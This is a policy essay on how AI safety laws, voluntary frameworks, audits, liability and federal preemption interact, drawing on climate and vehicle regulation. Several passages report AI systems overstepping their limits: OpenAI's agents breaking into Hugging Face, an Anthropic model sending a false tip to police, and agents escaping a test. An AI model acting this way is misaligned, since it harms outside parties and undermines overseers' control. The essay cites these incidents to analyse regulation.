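Gunningham and Sinclair's middle class of instrument combinations seems too broad. Roberts and Spence's hybrid of a price and a limit can do better than either alone because the two are designed together. Gunningham and Sinclair also make an exception for local pollution, such as farm chemicals in a sensitive river, where it matters which polluters make the cuts. Their complementary class needs a qualification too, because a voluntary program that aims at the same level as the legal limit adds nothing and may do harm. To predict a clash, a legislator can ask what each instrument leaves companies free to decide, and whether the other instrument depends on that freedom.

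One way to keep tools from undercutting one another is to hold one in reserve until another has missed a preset benchmark. But in their 2017 restatement, *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair advise against gradual escalation where there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophe or irreversible loss. For the worst AI risks, a government may therefore need several tools in force at once, and those tools must be compatible.

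### Emissions that moved elsewhere

Climate policy has well-studied examples of instruments interfering with one another. The European Union caps the total carbon emissions of its power stations, factories and internal flights, and companies trade allowances to emit. Some member countries also subsidize wind and solar power.

Suppose the cap is 1,000 tons. At an allowance price of *P* euros, power stations want to emit 800 − 5*P* tons and factories want to emit 700 − 5*P*. The price settles where the two amounts add up to the cap:

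$$(800 - 5P) + (700 - 5P) = 1000$$

The allowance price starts at €50. Subsidized wind farms then reduce the amount power stations would emit by 100 tons at every price, and the allowance price falls to €40.

| | Before the subsidy | After the subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance price | €50 | €40 |
| Power stations | 550 tons | 500 tons |
| Factories | 450 tons | 500 tons |
| Total | 1,000 tons | 1,000 tons |

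A minister could truthfully announce that power stations had cut their emissions by 50 tons, but factories would have increased theirs by the same amount. Economists call this the waterbed effect, because pushing down one part of a waterbed makes another rise.

In 2018 the EU changed its rules so that it cancels some allowances when companies have saved up too many. A subsidy that leaves allowances unused can now shrink the cap itself. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2019), in *Overlapping Climate Policies*, express the result as

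$$\Delta e^{*} = (1-L)(1-W)\,\Delta e$$

Δ*e* is the change in a country's own emissions at an unchanged allowance price, and Δ*e*\* is the final change across the system. *L* is the share of the cut that moves to other countries in the system, for example through imported electricity. *W* is the share that returns because allowances become cheaper, and is 1 under a fixed cap and 0 under a carbon tax.

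In the Kleinman Center's *Has Europe's Emissions Trading Scheme Taken Away a Country's Ability*, the same economists estimate that *W* was 0.21 in 2020 and 0.53 in 2025, and they assume it will be 1 again from 2030. Germany's phase-out of coal power has an estimated *L* of 0.55, because neighbors generate more electricity to fill the gap. Each 100 tons it cut in Germany therefore reduced European emissions by only 36 tons in 2020. German renewable subsidies have an estimated *L* of −0.5, because cheap wind and solar power also displaces coal and gas abroad, so each 100 tons they cut at home reduced European emissions by 119 tons that year. If *L* stayed the same, those figures fell to about 21 and 70 tons by 2025, and both would be zero from 2030. How much the same subsidy reduces European emissions, if at all, therefore depends on a rule that its designers don't control.

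Before the reform, the climate campaign group Sandbag (2016) disputed the size of the waterbed effect. It calculated that companies would use only 2 to 8 percent of freed allowances in the short term, because they already had a large surplus. That is plausible, since a cap has little effect when companies have more allowances than they need. But companies can save allowances for later use unless the government cancels them, so a surplus may only postpone the effect.

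The other example concerns American cars. Federal law limited the average fuel consumption of all the new cars a manufacturer sold nationwide. Fourteen states then planned stricter limits on greenhouse gases per mile for cars sold within their borders. Suppose the federal limit is an average of 4 gallons per 100 miles, and 40 percent of a company's sales are in states that require 3.7. The company can meet both limits by selling cars that use 4.2 gallons everywhere else:

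$$0.4 \times 3.7 + 0.6 \times 4.2 = 4.0$$

The state rule then saves no fuel. Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem (2009) simulated the real market in *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* and estimated that offsetting increases would cancel nearly 80 percent of the savings at first and more than 70 percent through 2020. Most of this came from the federal average, but higher prices for new cars would also lead some people to keep old, less efficient ones. The better technology that states hoped their rules would encourage everywhere helped only slightly, because it also makes the federal average easier to meet. The 2012 version, *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations*, found that each ton avoided would cost about twice as much once the offsets were counted.

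In May 2009 the federal government agreed to tighten its own limits and the states agreed to halt their effort, so the estimate remains a forecast. However, *The Role of State Policies* (Linn and McConnell, 2017) reached a similar conclusion about later state policies on new vehicles. In both the European and American cases, policymakers fixed the problem by changing the wider limit.

The major AI laws don't cap total risk or average it across a company's models. A developer that does extra safety work in one state thus gains no permission to do less in another. Conflicts between AI tools mostly work through other incentives:

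| Combination | Predicted conflict | Evidence so far in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and liability | Companies stay silent | California sued a company that had disclosed an incident, but nobody has shown that fear of lawsuits kept another silent |
| A duty to obey a framework and freedom to write it | Companies make vaguer promises | Companies have weakened promises, but they did so before the duty existed too |
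| Audits and payment by the audited company | Auditors become lenient | Companies choose their assessors, but nobody has measured leniency |
| Voluntary commitments and binding rules | Companies do only the legal minimum | Companies have dropped voluntary promises, but apparently for other reasons |
| Public money and oversight | Officials protect suppliers | None, only examples from other fields |
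| Strict domestic rules and foreign open models | Risky activity moves abroad | Companies cite competition, but nobody has measured a shift |

### Candor and lawsuits

An incident report can help a victim win a lawsuit, so liability can discourage the reporting that regulators rely on. Suppose *D* is the cost of a lawsuit to the developer, *r* is the chance that reporting leads to one, *q* is the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident, and *F* is the fine for hiding it. If discovery always leads to a lawsuit, reporting is cheaper when

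$$r\,D < q\,(D+F)$$

If a lawsuit costs $200 million, a report has a 50 percent chance of leading to one, and a failure to report has a 10 percent chance of being discovered and fined $1 million, then reporting costs $100 million on average and staying silent costs about $20 million. Reporting would become cheaper than silence if the fine exceeded $800 million or the chance of discovery reached 50 percent.

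California partly separated transparency from liability. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators gave up liability provisions in SB 53. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, State Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as a move away from liability and toward transparency. But ordinary liability law still applied. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and California later sued OpenAI.

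Other developers may now hesitate to disclose incidents, though it is too early to tell. The break-in is also a weak test of candor, since the victim could have discovered and announced it. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police is a better test, because the police were unlikely to trace it to an AI. Anthropic disclosed the tip, but it did so before the lawsuit, and the harm was small.

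A legislature could stop plaintiffs from using the report itself in court while leaving them free to use the company's logs and other evidence. If this cut the chance of a lawsuit from 50 to 5 percent, reporting would cost the company $10 million in the example, less than staying silent. The protection should cover only prompt and complete reports, and the regulator should be able to tell victims what happened. Otherwise, a company could use a report to conceal a serious case. American aviation regulators offer similar leniency to people who quickly report accidental violations.

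### Companies that write their own promises

California requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, which rewards modest promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether those promises have weakened. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. Of 306 substantive changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 percent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments, so those 230 were slightly under half of all the changes.

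Some promises became vaguer, as critics would expect. Google DeepMind defined one threshold as AI accelerating research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The new version omits the number and refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that xAI had added discretionary language to commitments that an earlier version of its framework introduced with "would". It also cautions that a company may simplify its public document while improving its internal practice.

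The timing doesn't suggest that SB 53 caused the weakening. Before the law took effect in January 2026, 78 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72 percent afterwards, counting only revisions that companies explained publicly. But companies may have acted in anticipation of the law, and three revisions before it and five after are too few to be conclusive. Zhu also relied on AI models for much of the classification and settled the disputed cases personally, with no independent human check, though using different AI models changed the main results by only a few percentage points.

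SB 53's fines are probably too small to make companies cut many promises. Suppose a company makes 40 promises and has a 5 percent chance of breaking each one in a year. At $1 million per violation, its expected fines are $2 million a year, which is at most 0.4 percent of a large developer's revenue. If legislators raised the maximum fine to $100 million to improve enforcement, expected fines could reach $200 million, and the company would have a much stronger reason to make fewer promises. Stronger penalties could therefore make this conflict worse unless the law also set minimum contents.

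In December 2025, Anthropic published a framework for complying with SB 53 and said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their transparency practices. Two months later, it openly dropped a major voluntary promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old policy had committed the company to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

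Anthropic (2026) gave these reasons for the new policy:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
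- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

An Anthropic executive also told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". None of these reasons concerns the legal risk of breaking a promise. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments. The new policy replaced some hard commitments with public goals that the company will grade itself on, but it also added regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviews of them.

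Anthropic's conduct has since been stricter than its promises in at least one respect. On November 30, 2026, it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). But the company can end the pause whenever it likes, and the pause doesn't stop training or internal use.

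A company may revise its safety framework because it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and early evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI later placed Astra at that level, which called for stronger safeguards. The company's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

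A public explanation doesn't always reveal which kind of revision has occurred. In Zhu's sample, company explanations left out the commitment, the direction of change, or both in 64 percent of cases. By this strict test, they missed 70 percent of weakenings and 52 percent of improvements. By a lenient test that accepts a mention of the general subject, they still missed 30 percent of all cases. For example, Anthropic's February explanation did not mention that security-audit commitments had moved to its compliance document, a change that might even have made them easier to enforce.

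Zhu proposes that companies list every substantive change and its direction. A marked-up copy does most of this automatically. In one case Zhu traced, the marked-up copy showed all five substantive changes, while the written summaries missed two. A legislature could also bar any weaker version from taking effect until 30 days after publication, so that a company can't release a model under it before anyone notices. Neither measure would stop a company from openly making vague promises. To prevent that, the law has to specify some tests and safeguards itself.

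### Auditors who depend on their clients

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it. Suppose a five-year contract is worth $25 million, and a harsh report creates a 30 percent chance of losing it. The auditor's expected loss from a harsh report is then $7.5 million. If a lenient report carries a 1 percent chance of a scandal that would cost the auditor $100 million, the expected loss from leniency is only $1 million. The scandal would have to cost the auditor $750 million for the two expected losses to be equal.

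This conflict has appeared in other industries, as with Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. There is less evidence for AI, partly because no standardized external audits exist (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with procedures for disclosing conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publishing results. Anthropic says it will appoint reviewers who have no major conflicts of interest. These safeguards are useful, but each company still chooses who examines it.

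Some assessors still disclose things companies might prefer to keep quiet, as METR did with Anthropic's redactions. But METR is a nonprofit, and commercial auditors in a large market might behave differently.

A regulator could assign auditors, pay them from a levy on developers and fix the length of each contract in advance. An auditor could then write a harsh report without losing income, at least until its next assignment. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's November proposals include independent monitors in AI laboratories. The state would have to recruit them carefully, since former employees of the laboratories may be the easiest experts to find. Auditors also need to compare a company's framework with earlier versions to notice any standard the company has quietly lowered.

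### Promises above the legal minimum

Gunningham and Sinclair expect voluntary measures to help when they go beyond a binding rule. But the criminologist Peter Grabosky, cited in Capano and Howlett's *The State of Policy Instrument Analysis* (2019), found that combining binding regulation with voluntary compliance can be counterproductive. For example, a company may stop at the legal minimum, or officials may treat a voluntary promise as a reason to delay a rule.

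Voluntary AI frameworks seem to have encouraged legislation more than they delayed it. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that the principles behind them later helped inform laws in California, New York and Europe. This is the company's own account, but the laws require much of what the frameworks introduced.

Voluntary promises have since weakened, but competition explains this better than regulation does. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety, which puts it under steady pressure to weaken its commitments. If that is right, a binding rule could protect some voluntary practices by imposing the same cost on every developer. Nobody has shown that a legal minimum has made an AI company do less, though SB 53 has been in force for less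 than a year.

American nuclear power shows how the two kinds of rule can support each other. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry created its own body to improve safety through education and peer pressure. Some plants did not respond, and after five frustrating years the body turned to the government regulator, which could close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair call the regulator the "gorilla in the closet" and credit it with making the voluntary scheme succeed.

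For AI, a legislature could turn a voluntary practice into law once most leading developers follow it, then encourage them to go further. The law would need to leave them room to improve by setting a minimum result rather than prescribing one exact technology. Gunningham and Sinclair would also offer lighter administrative requirements to firms that go well beyond the minimum. For frontier AI, preference in public contracts would be a safer reward, because regulators may need full information most when a company appears to be doing well.

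### Governments as customers and investors

A government that depends on an AI model may hesitate to suspend it. Suppose hospitals and the tax office use the same model, and a regulator finds a serious fault. An emergency suspension order would protect the public but interrupt services that ministers are responsible for. Public investment creates a similar problem, because ministers who promised growth may not welcome evidence that a company they supported is unsafe.

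No AI case appears to have confirmed this prediction. The nearest examples come from environmental policy. Australia made voluntary agreements with industry to reduce greenhouse gases while giving generous tax subsidies for diesel fuel. Gunningham and Sinclair recommend removing such incentives first. But governments can't simply stop buying AI, because it has already helped British officials find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

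Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a department that also funds research across many fields. That arrangement could soften the institute's warnings, but its letter to the prime minister about AI outpacing human control suggests that the arrangement hasn't silenced them. The institute has no power to stop a model, so it hasn't faced the hardest form of the conflict between funding research and warning about AI.

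The government could give enforcement to a body that neither buys nor promotes AI, much as Congress separated crash investigators from the transport department. Public buyers could keep a second supplier and practice switching to it, so that suspending a model would be less disruptive. Their contracts could also let them stop using a model without penalty when a regulator finds a serious fault. These measures would cost money and would not remove all political pressure, but fewer safety decisions would also shut down a public service.

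### Strict rules at home, open models abroad

Users who dislike a domestic rule can download a foreign model instead. The British institute's tests suggest that some of these are only a few months behind closed models at hacking. Foreign developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, to reproduce some of the abilities that domestic rules are meant to control.

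Strict domestic rules may push some users to more permissive foreign models. This resembles leakage in climate policy, although nobody has measured it for AI. Suppose people make 1,000 dangerous requests to domestic models, which help with 10 percent of them. A strict rule cuts that share to 5 percent, but some people switch to a foreign model that helps with 40 percent of their requests.

| Requests that move abroad | Dangerous requests that get help |
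|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 85 |
| 200 | 120 |

Without the rule, 100 requests would get help, so the rule does more harm than good if more than about 143 requests move abroad. The break-even point depends on how many dangerous users are willing and able to switch, which governments could study before adopting such a rule.

People sometimes switch quickly to foreign alternatives. The Netherlands introduced a tax on air travel in July 2008, and the Kleinman Center's digest reports that nearby Belgian and German airports gained about half as many passengers as Dutch airports lost. The government abolished the tax a year later. Switching AI models can be easier than driving to another country, but a foreign model may lack the skill an attacker needs.

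The comparison also covers only misuse. A domestic rule can still prevent a company's own agents from escaping a test, even if foreign models exist. If foreign developers learn from domestic models, rules that delay a release or detect mass copying may also slow progress abroad. Leakage would then be partly negative, as it is for German renewable subsidies. The size of this effect depends largely on how much foreign laboratories rely on distillation rather than their own research.

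Legislators can reduce leakage by choosing carefully where a rule applies. The state car limits covered cars registered in a state, wherever they were built, so manufacturers couldn't escape them by moving a factory. A government could apply its AI rules to every model that companies sell or host in the country, including foreign ones. Such rules would not reach someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. To limit that use, a government needs either agreements with the countries where developers publish such models or defenses that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as fixing software weaknesses before the skill to exploit them spreads.

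## What happens when new rules are added to old ones?

Instruments often clash because nobody designed them together. Legislatures usually pass one measure at a time, under changing leaders, and each new measure has to work alongside the ones already in force.

### Patching and packaging

Howlett and Rayner contrast two ways to improve a mix. Packaging means designing all the tools together so that they strengthen one another. Patching means changing parts of an existing mix, much as software updates fix flaws in a program. Researchers long preferred packaging, but the people who benefit from existing tools defend them, so governments can seldom do it outside a new policy area or a rare overhaul of an old one.

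Those people also affect which patches are possible. They may not object to layering if the government leaves their own tool alone. They may accept conversion if a new goal would bring their tool more political support. A minor addition can later become the main tool as officials tighten its settings and supporters of the older tools switch to it.

Patching also takes less knowledge than packaging. Adding an eleventh tool to a mix of ten creates ten new pairs that might conflict, whereas a fresh package of 11 has 55, and nobody has seen any of them in operation. Patching is therefore the better choice when the existing tools work tolerably well and the government is too uncertain to design a complete replacement. It works badly when the fault lies in something the tools share. For example, if several laws use a definition of "incident" that leaves out near misses, a shorter reporting deadline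 won't make companies report near misses under any of them.

### How American rules accumulated

In 2023, hardly any American law dealt specifically with frontier AI, so Congress was unusually free to write one from scratch. But companies, presidents and states acted first.

| Date | Step | Process |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | Layering on general law |
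| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations | Layering |
| May 2024 | Companies promise at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks | Layering |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Removal without replacement |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | California, New York and Illinois pass frontier AI laws | Layering, and conversion of voluntary frameworks into legal duties |
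| December 2025 | President Trump orders agencies to challenge state AI laws | Attempted removal |
| June 2026 | A House draft proposes a three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | Proposed partial replacement |
| November 2026 | The revised bill's sponsors propose keeping stronger state rules | Proposed layering |

Parts of a measure can stay in use after the measure ends. CSIS notes that most state bills still use the computing threshold from Biden's order as their reference point, although the order has been revoked.

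The states copied one another selectively. After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, state bills put less weight on liability and more on transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the leading bills in California, New York and Michigan overlapped heavily. In response to DeepSeek's success, an earlier version of New York's bill covered cheaper models made by distillation, but legislators dropped that part and adopted California's approach. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to include a duty to hire outside evaluators, then removed it before the final vote. Illinois later kept a similar duty.

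CSIS attributes much of this similarity to the same people working on many of the rules. Rishi Bommasani, for instance, co-wrote the California report on frontier AI and helped lead a working group on the EU's Code of Practice. A few large companies also lobbied almost everywhere.

Meanwhile, opponents of state regulation tried to block it by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025. A president can't repeal a state law, so on December 11 President Trump used an order to put pressure on the states instead. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also sought to deny part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws, and directed the Federal Communications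 Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

This kind of pressure may work without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits can't fully explain the change, because the legislature had already postponed the original law once.

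In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). This is conversion, the use of an old tool for a new purpose, and it shows the usual risk that the tool will fit the new purpose poorly. Congress did not design export controls for frontier models, and Anthropic had no formal process for contesting the decision. Bullock takes the episode as evidence that Congress should act, because otherwise security agencies will improvise.

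The House draft of the same month would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but Roll Call found no distinction in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Nobody could say exactly how many other laws the draft would override. It exempted rules on how companies offer and use AI after deployment. But a company might have to retrain its model to comply with a child-safety rule for chatbots, and retraining counts as development. Bullock expects courts to consider a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban effectively regulated slaughterhouses.

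The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan's office announced a further change that would let stronger state laws remain in force.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a ceiling also displaces stronger ones. The June draft gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so the choice between a floor and a ceiling would have made a considerable difference for two states.

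| | State's own deadline | With a federal floor | With a federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| California | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |
| A state with no law | None | 15 days | 15 days |

The usual argument for a ceiling is cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety laws, which apply to a few developers, most of them rich.

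These developers may have to report one incident to three states on different deadlines, and a federal floor would add a fourth report. These duties overlap but don't conflict, because a company that meets the shortest deadline meets them all. If a state rule made it impossible to obey a federal one, the federal rule would override it under existing constitutional law, even without a new preemption clause. Two states could still impose contradictory duties, for example if one required companies to publish test details that another required them to keep secret. The three frontier laws are so similar that this hasn't been much of a problem so far.

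Bullock's better argument for federal rules is that states lack the capacity to run a complicated system. California can make xAI publish a safety framework but has no realistic way to make that framework detailed. The Commerce Department has decades of experience writing technical regulations and could set minimum standards for such documents. However, this argument supports a federal floor as much as a federal ceiling.

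Supporters of a floor want states to keep experimenting and to act as a backup. Suppose a federal law has a 30 percent chance of leaving out a duty that turns out to be essential, and each of three states has a 40 percent chance of adding it in time. With a ceiling, the chance that nobody imposes the duty stays at 30 percent. With a floor, if the states act independently, it is

$$0.3 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.065$$

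or 6.5 percent. If the states simply copy one another, it is 18 percent. The second figure may be closer to the truth. California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident, so neither law clearly covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Still, Illinois's audit requirement shows that copies can differ in useful ways.

Now suppose each state's rules cost five developers $5 million apiece a year, or $75 million in total. If the states copy one another, the floor lowers the chance of a missing duty by 12 percentage points. The floor is then worth its cost if the duty would prevent more than $625 million of harm a year. This calculation leaves out the chance that a state adds a harmful rule. Such a rule could affect the whole country, because companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*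 argues. Residents of other states then live with a rule they had no vote on. That is a fair objection to leaving everything to California, although those residents also share the benefits of a good rule.

Timing makes a frozen ceiling especially risky. If Congress had passed the June draft that summer, the freeze would have lasted until the summer of 2029. The AI Futures Project's forecasters judged in their November 2026 update that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. His main reason is that it would block the state laws of 2027 to 2029, which he thinks may be much more ambitious than today's.

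A gap could also open between the old rules and the new ones. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules first and Congress then adopts them and preempts the states. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that preemption can start immediately, while the evaluation methods and auditors the blueprint relies on don't exist yet. Definitions take time too. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later the definition of a reportable incident still wasn't settled. Congress could avoid the gap by ending each state duty only when the equivalent federal duty is in operation.

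A federal floor can be difficult to apply because someone has to decide which state laws are stronger. For example, a state might require reports within 72 hours but only for incidents that cause injury, while the federal law allows 15 days but also covers near misses. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might find either one stronger. It would be simpler to compare them duty by duty, keeping the state's deadline for injuries and the federal duty for everything else.

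The two sides' positions are closer than their slogans. Bullock would accept a federal ceiling that displaced state duties only where Congress provides a strong federal equivalent. Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar view but insists that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The remaining question is how quickly the federal rules could be tightened, because a ceiling is much less dangerous if an agency can raise the standard each year than if raising it takes another act of Congress.

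### The EU's package and its patches

The European Union came closer to packaging. In 2021 the Commission proposed a single AI law that sorted uses by risk. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, negotiators hurriedly added a chapter on general-purpose models, so the law already included a patch when it entered into force in August 2024.

The Code of Practice later added detail to the Act's broad duties for the most powerful of these models, shortly before those duties began to apply. Keeping the detail in a separate Code lets the Commission update it without reopening the Act, but it also gave companies a second chance to bargain. For example, the Code calls for outside evaluators, but a developer can skip them if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts, as CSIS explains.

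In November 2025 the Commission proposed a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. But the technical standards that companies would need in order to comply were late, and some member countries had been slow to appoint regulators. The Commission proposed letting these duties start as late as December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it proposed August 2028 instead of August 2027.

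A delay of this sort resembles drift because AI spreads through hiring and medicine while the old rules stay in place, but it isn't drift in the strict sense because it changes the law. Supporters could reasonably say that companies can't follow standards that don't exist. Critics could answer that companies that prepared on time would lose their advantage over those that waited, and that the next deadline would be less credible.

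The package did not postpone the duties for frontier models. It proposed giving the AI Office more responsibility, including supervision of applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The package was therefore mostly layering for frontier AI, but a change of calibration for high-risk uses.

The EU and the United States face the same sequencing problem. The EU set deadlines before its standards were ready, and Congress has considered preempting state laws before federal standards exist. The EU's mistake is less harmful because privacy, product-safety and discrimination laws still apply during a delay, whereas preemption would remove rules already in force.

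### Britain's slower path

In March 2023 the British government decided against a general AI law and instead gave existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, principles to apply in their own fields. That November it added a new layer, the institute that tests frontier models, without changing the older regulators' tools.

In July 2024 the new UK government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but more than a year later it had not published a bill. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more attention to crime and national security, a mild form of conversion. The United States did something similar when it turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

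Britain's approach has preserved more options than a purely passive one would have. Britain did not commit to a computing threshold that might soon be out of date, and its institute spent the time building expertise. But its general laws have drifted as models changed, because nobody gave an existing regulator clear responsibility for models that aren't yet in use. The institute also still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. A short law giving it a right of access could fix this and would be a much easier patch than a full licensing system.

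### Keeping layers workable

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. The rule's supporters therefore have to win its renewal, which can make opponents more willing to accept it as an experiment. The June draft applied a sunset clause to preemption itself, so states would have regained their powers automatically after three years.

A temporary freeze on AI rules might not expire automatically, because it could gain defenders while it is in force. In 1998 Congress passed a three-year moratorium on state taxes on internet access, then extended it several times and made it permanent in 2016. By then an industry had grown used to the exemption, and states without such taxes had little reason to fight for them.

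A sunset clause can also end a useful rule by accident. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025. Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped delay a long-term renewal. These two cases show opposite failures, but they are too few to show which is more common.

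Whether a rule should expire by default depends on whether keeping an unnecessary rule would cost more than losing a necessary one. Suppose a safety rule has a 30 percent chance of being unnecessary after five years. Keeping it if it is unnecessary would waste $2 billion, and losing it if it is still necessary would cost $20 billion. Without a sunset clause, legislators have an even chance of failing to repeal an unnecessary rule, for an expected loss of $0.3 billion. With one, they drop unnecessary rules but have a 10 percent chance of failing to renew a necessary one, for an expected loss of $1.4 billion. Sunset clauses therefore suit costly rules against moderate harms better than they suit safeguards against catastrophe.

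Scheduled reviews avoid accidental lapses because the rule stays in force during the review. But agencies often miss their deadlines, and the reviews in American AI laws are fairly weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California's SB 53 provides only for an annual report, despite stating that it may go out of date. The June draft also called for yearly advice on definitions, but not until 2028. A legislature could strengthen such reviews by letting an agency's proposed change take effect unless legislators vote against it within, say, 90 days. The EU already uses a version of this procedure for its computing threshold.

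Recognition deals with duplicate rules rather than old ones. A government treats a company as complying with its rule if the company complies with an equivalent rule elsewhere. California's SB 53 does this for incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards are substantially similar to the state's or stricter. A developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, and California treats it as compliant to the extent that it does. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the federal rule doesn't have to require a report to California.

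Under this arrangement, companies would file a single report, which is much of what they want from a ceiling, and California could still refuse to recognize a weak federal rule. But if the report goes only to Washington, California's officials may not learn about an incident in their own state unless the federal agency passes the report on. The state could make sharing these reports a condition of recognizing the federal rule.

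Recognition between countries can take a long time to arrange. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed in principle to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but they never put that part of the agreement fully into effect. They revised it in 2017, and the FDA did not finish approving the inspectorates of every EU member until July 2019. Each side first had to satisfy itself that the other's inspectors were competent. Few countries have experienced inspectors for frontier AI whom others could assess in this way.

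Recognizing another regulator's decisions can also spread its mistakes. European regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, so they repeated its failure. They did their own review before letting the plane fly again in January 2021. AI regulators could begin by recognizing one another's reporting forms and deadlines, where a mistake would do little harm, and keep at least two independent assessments of whether a dangerous model is safe to release.
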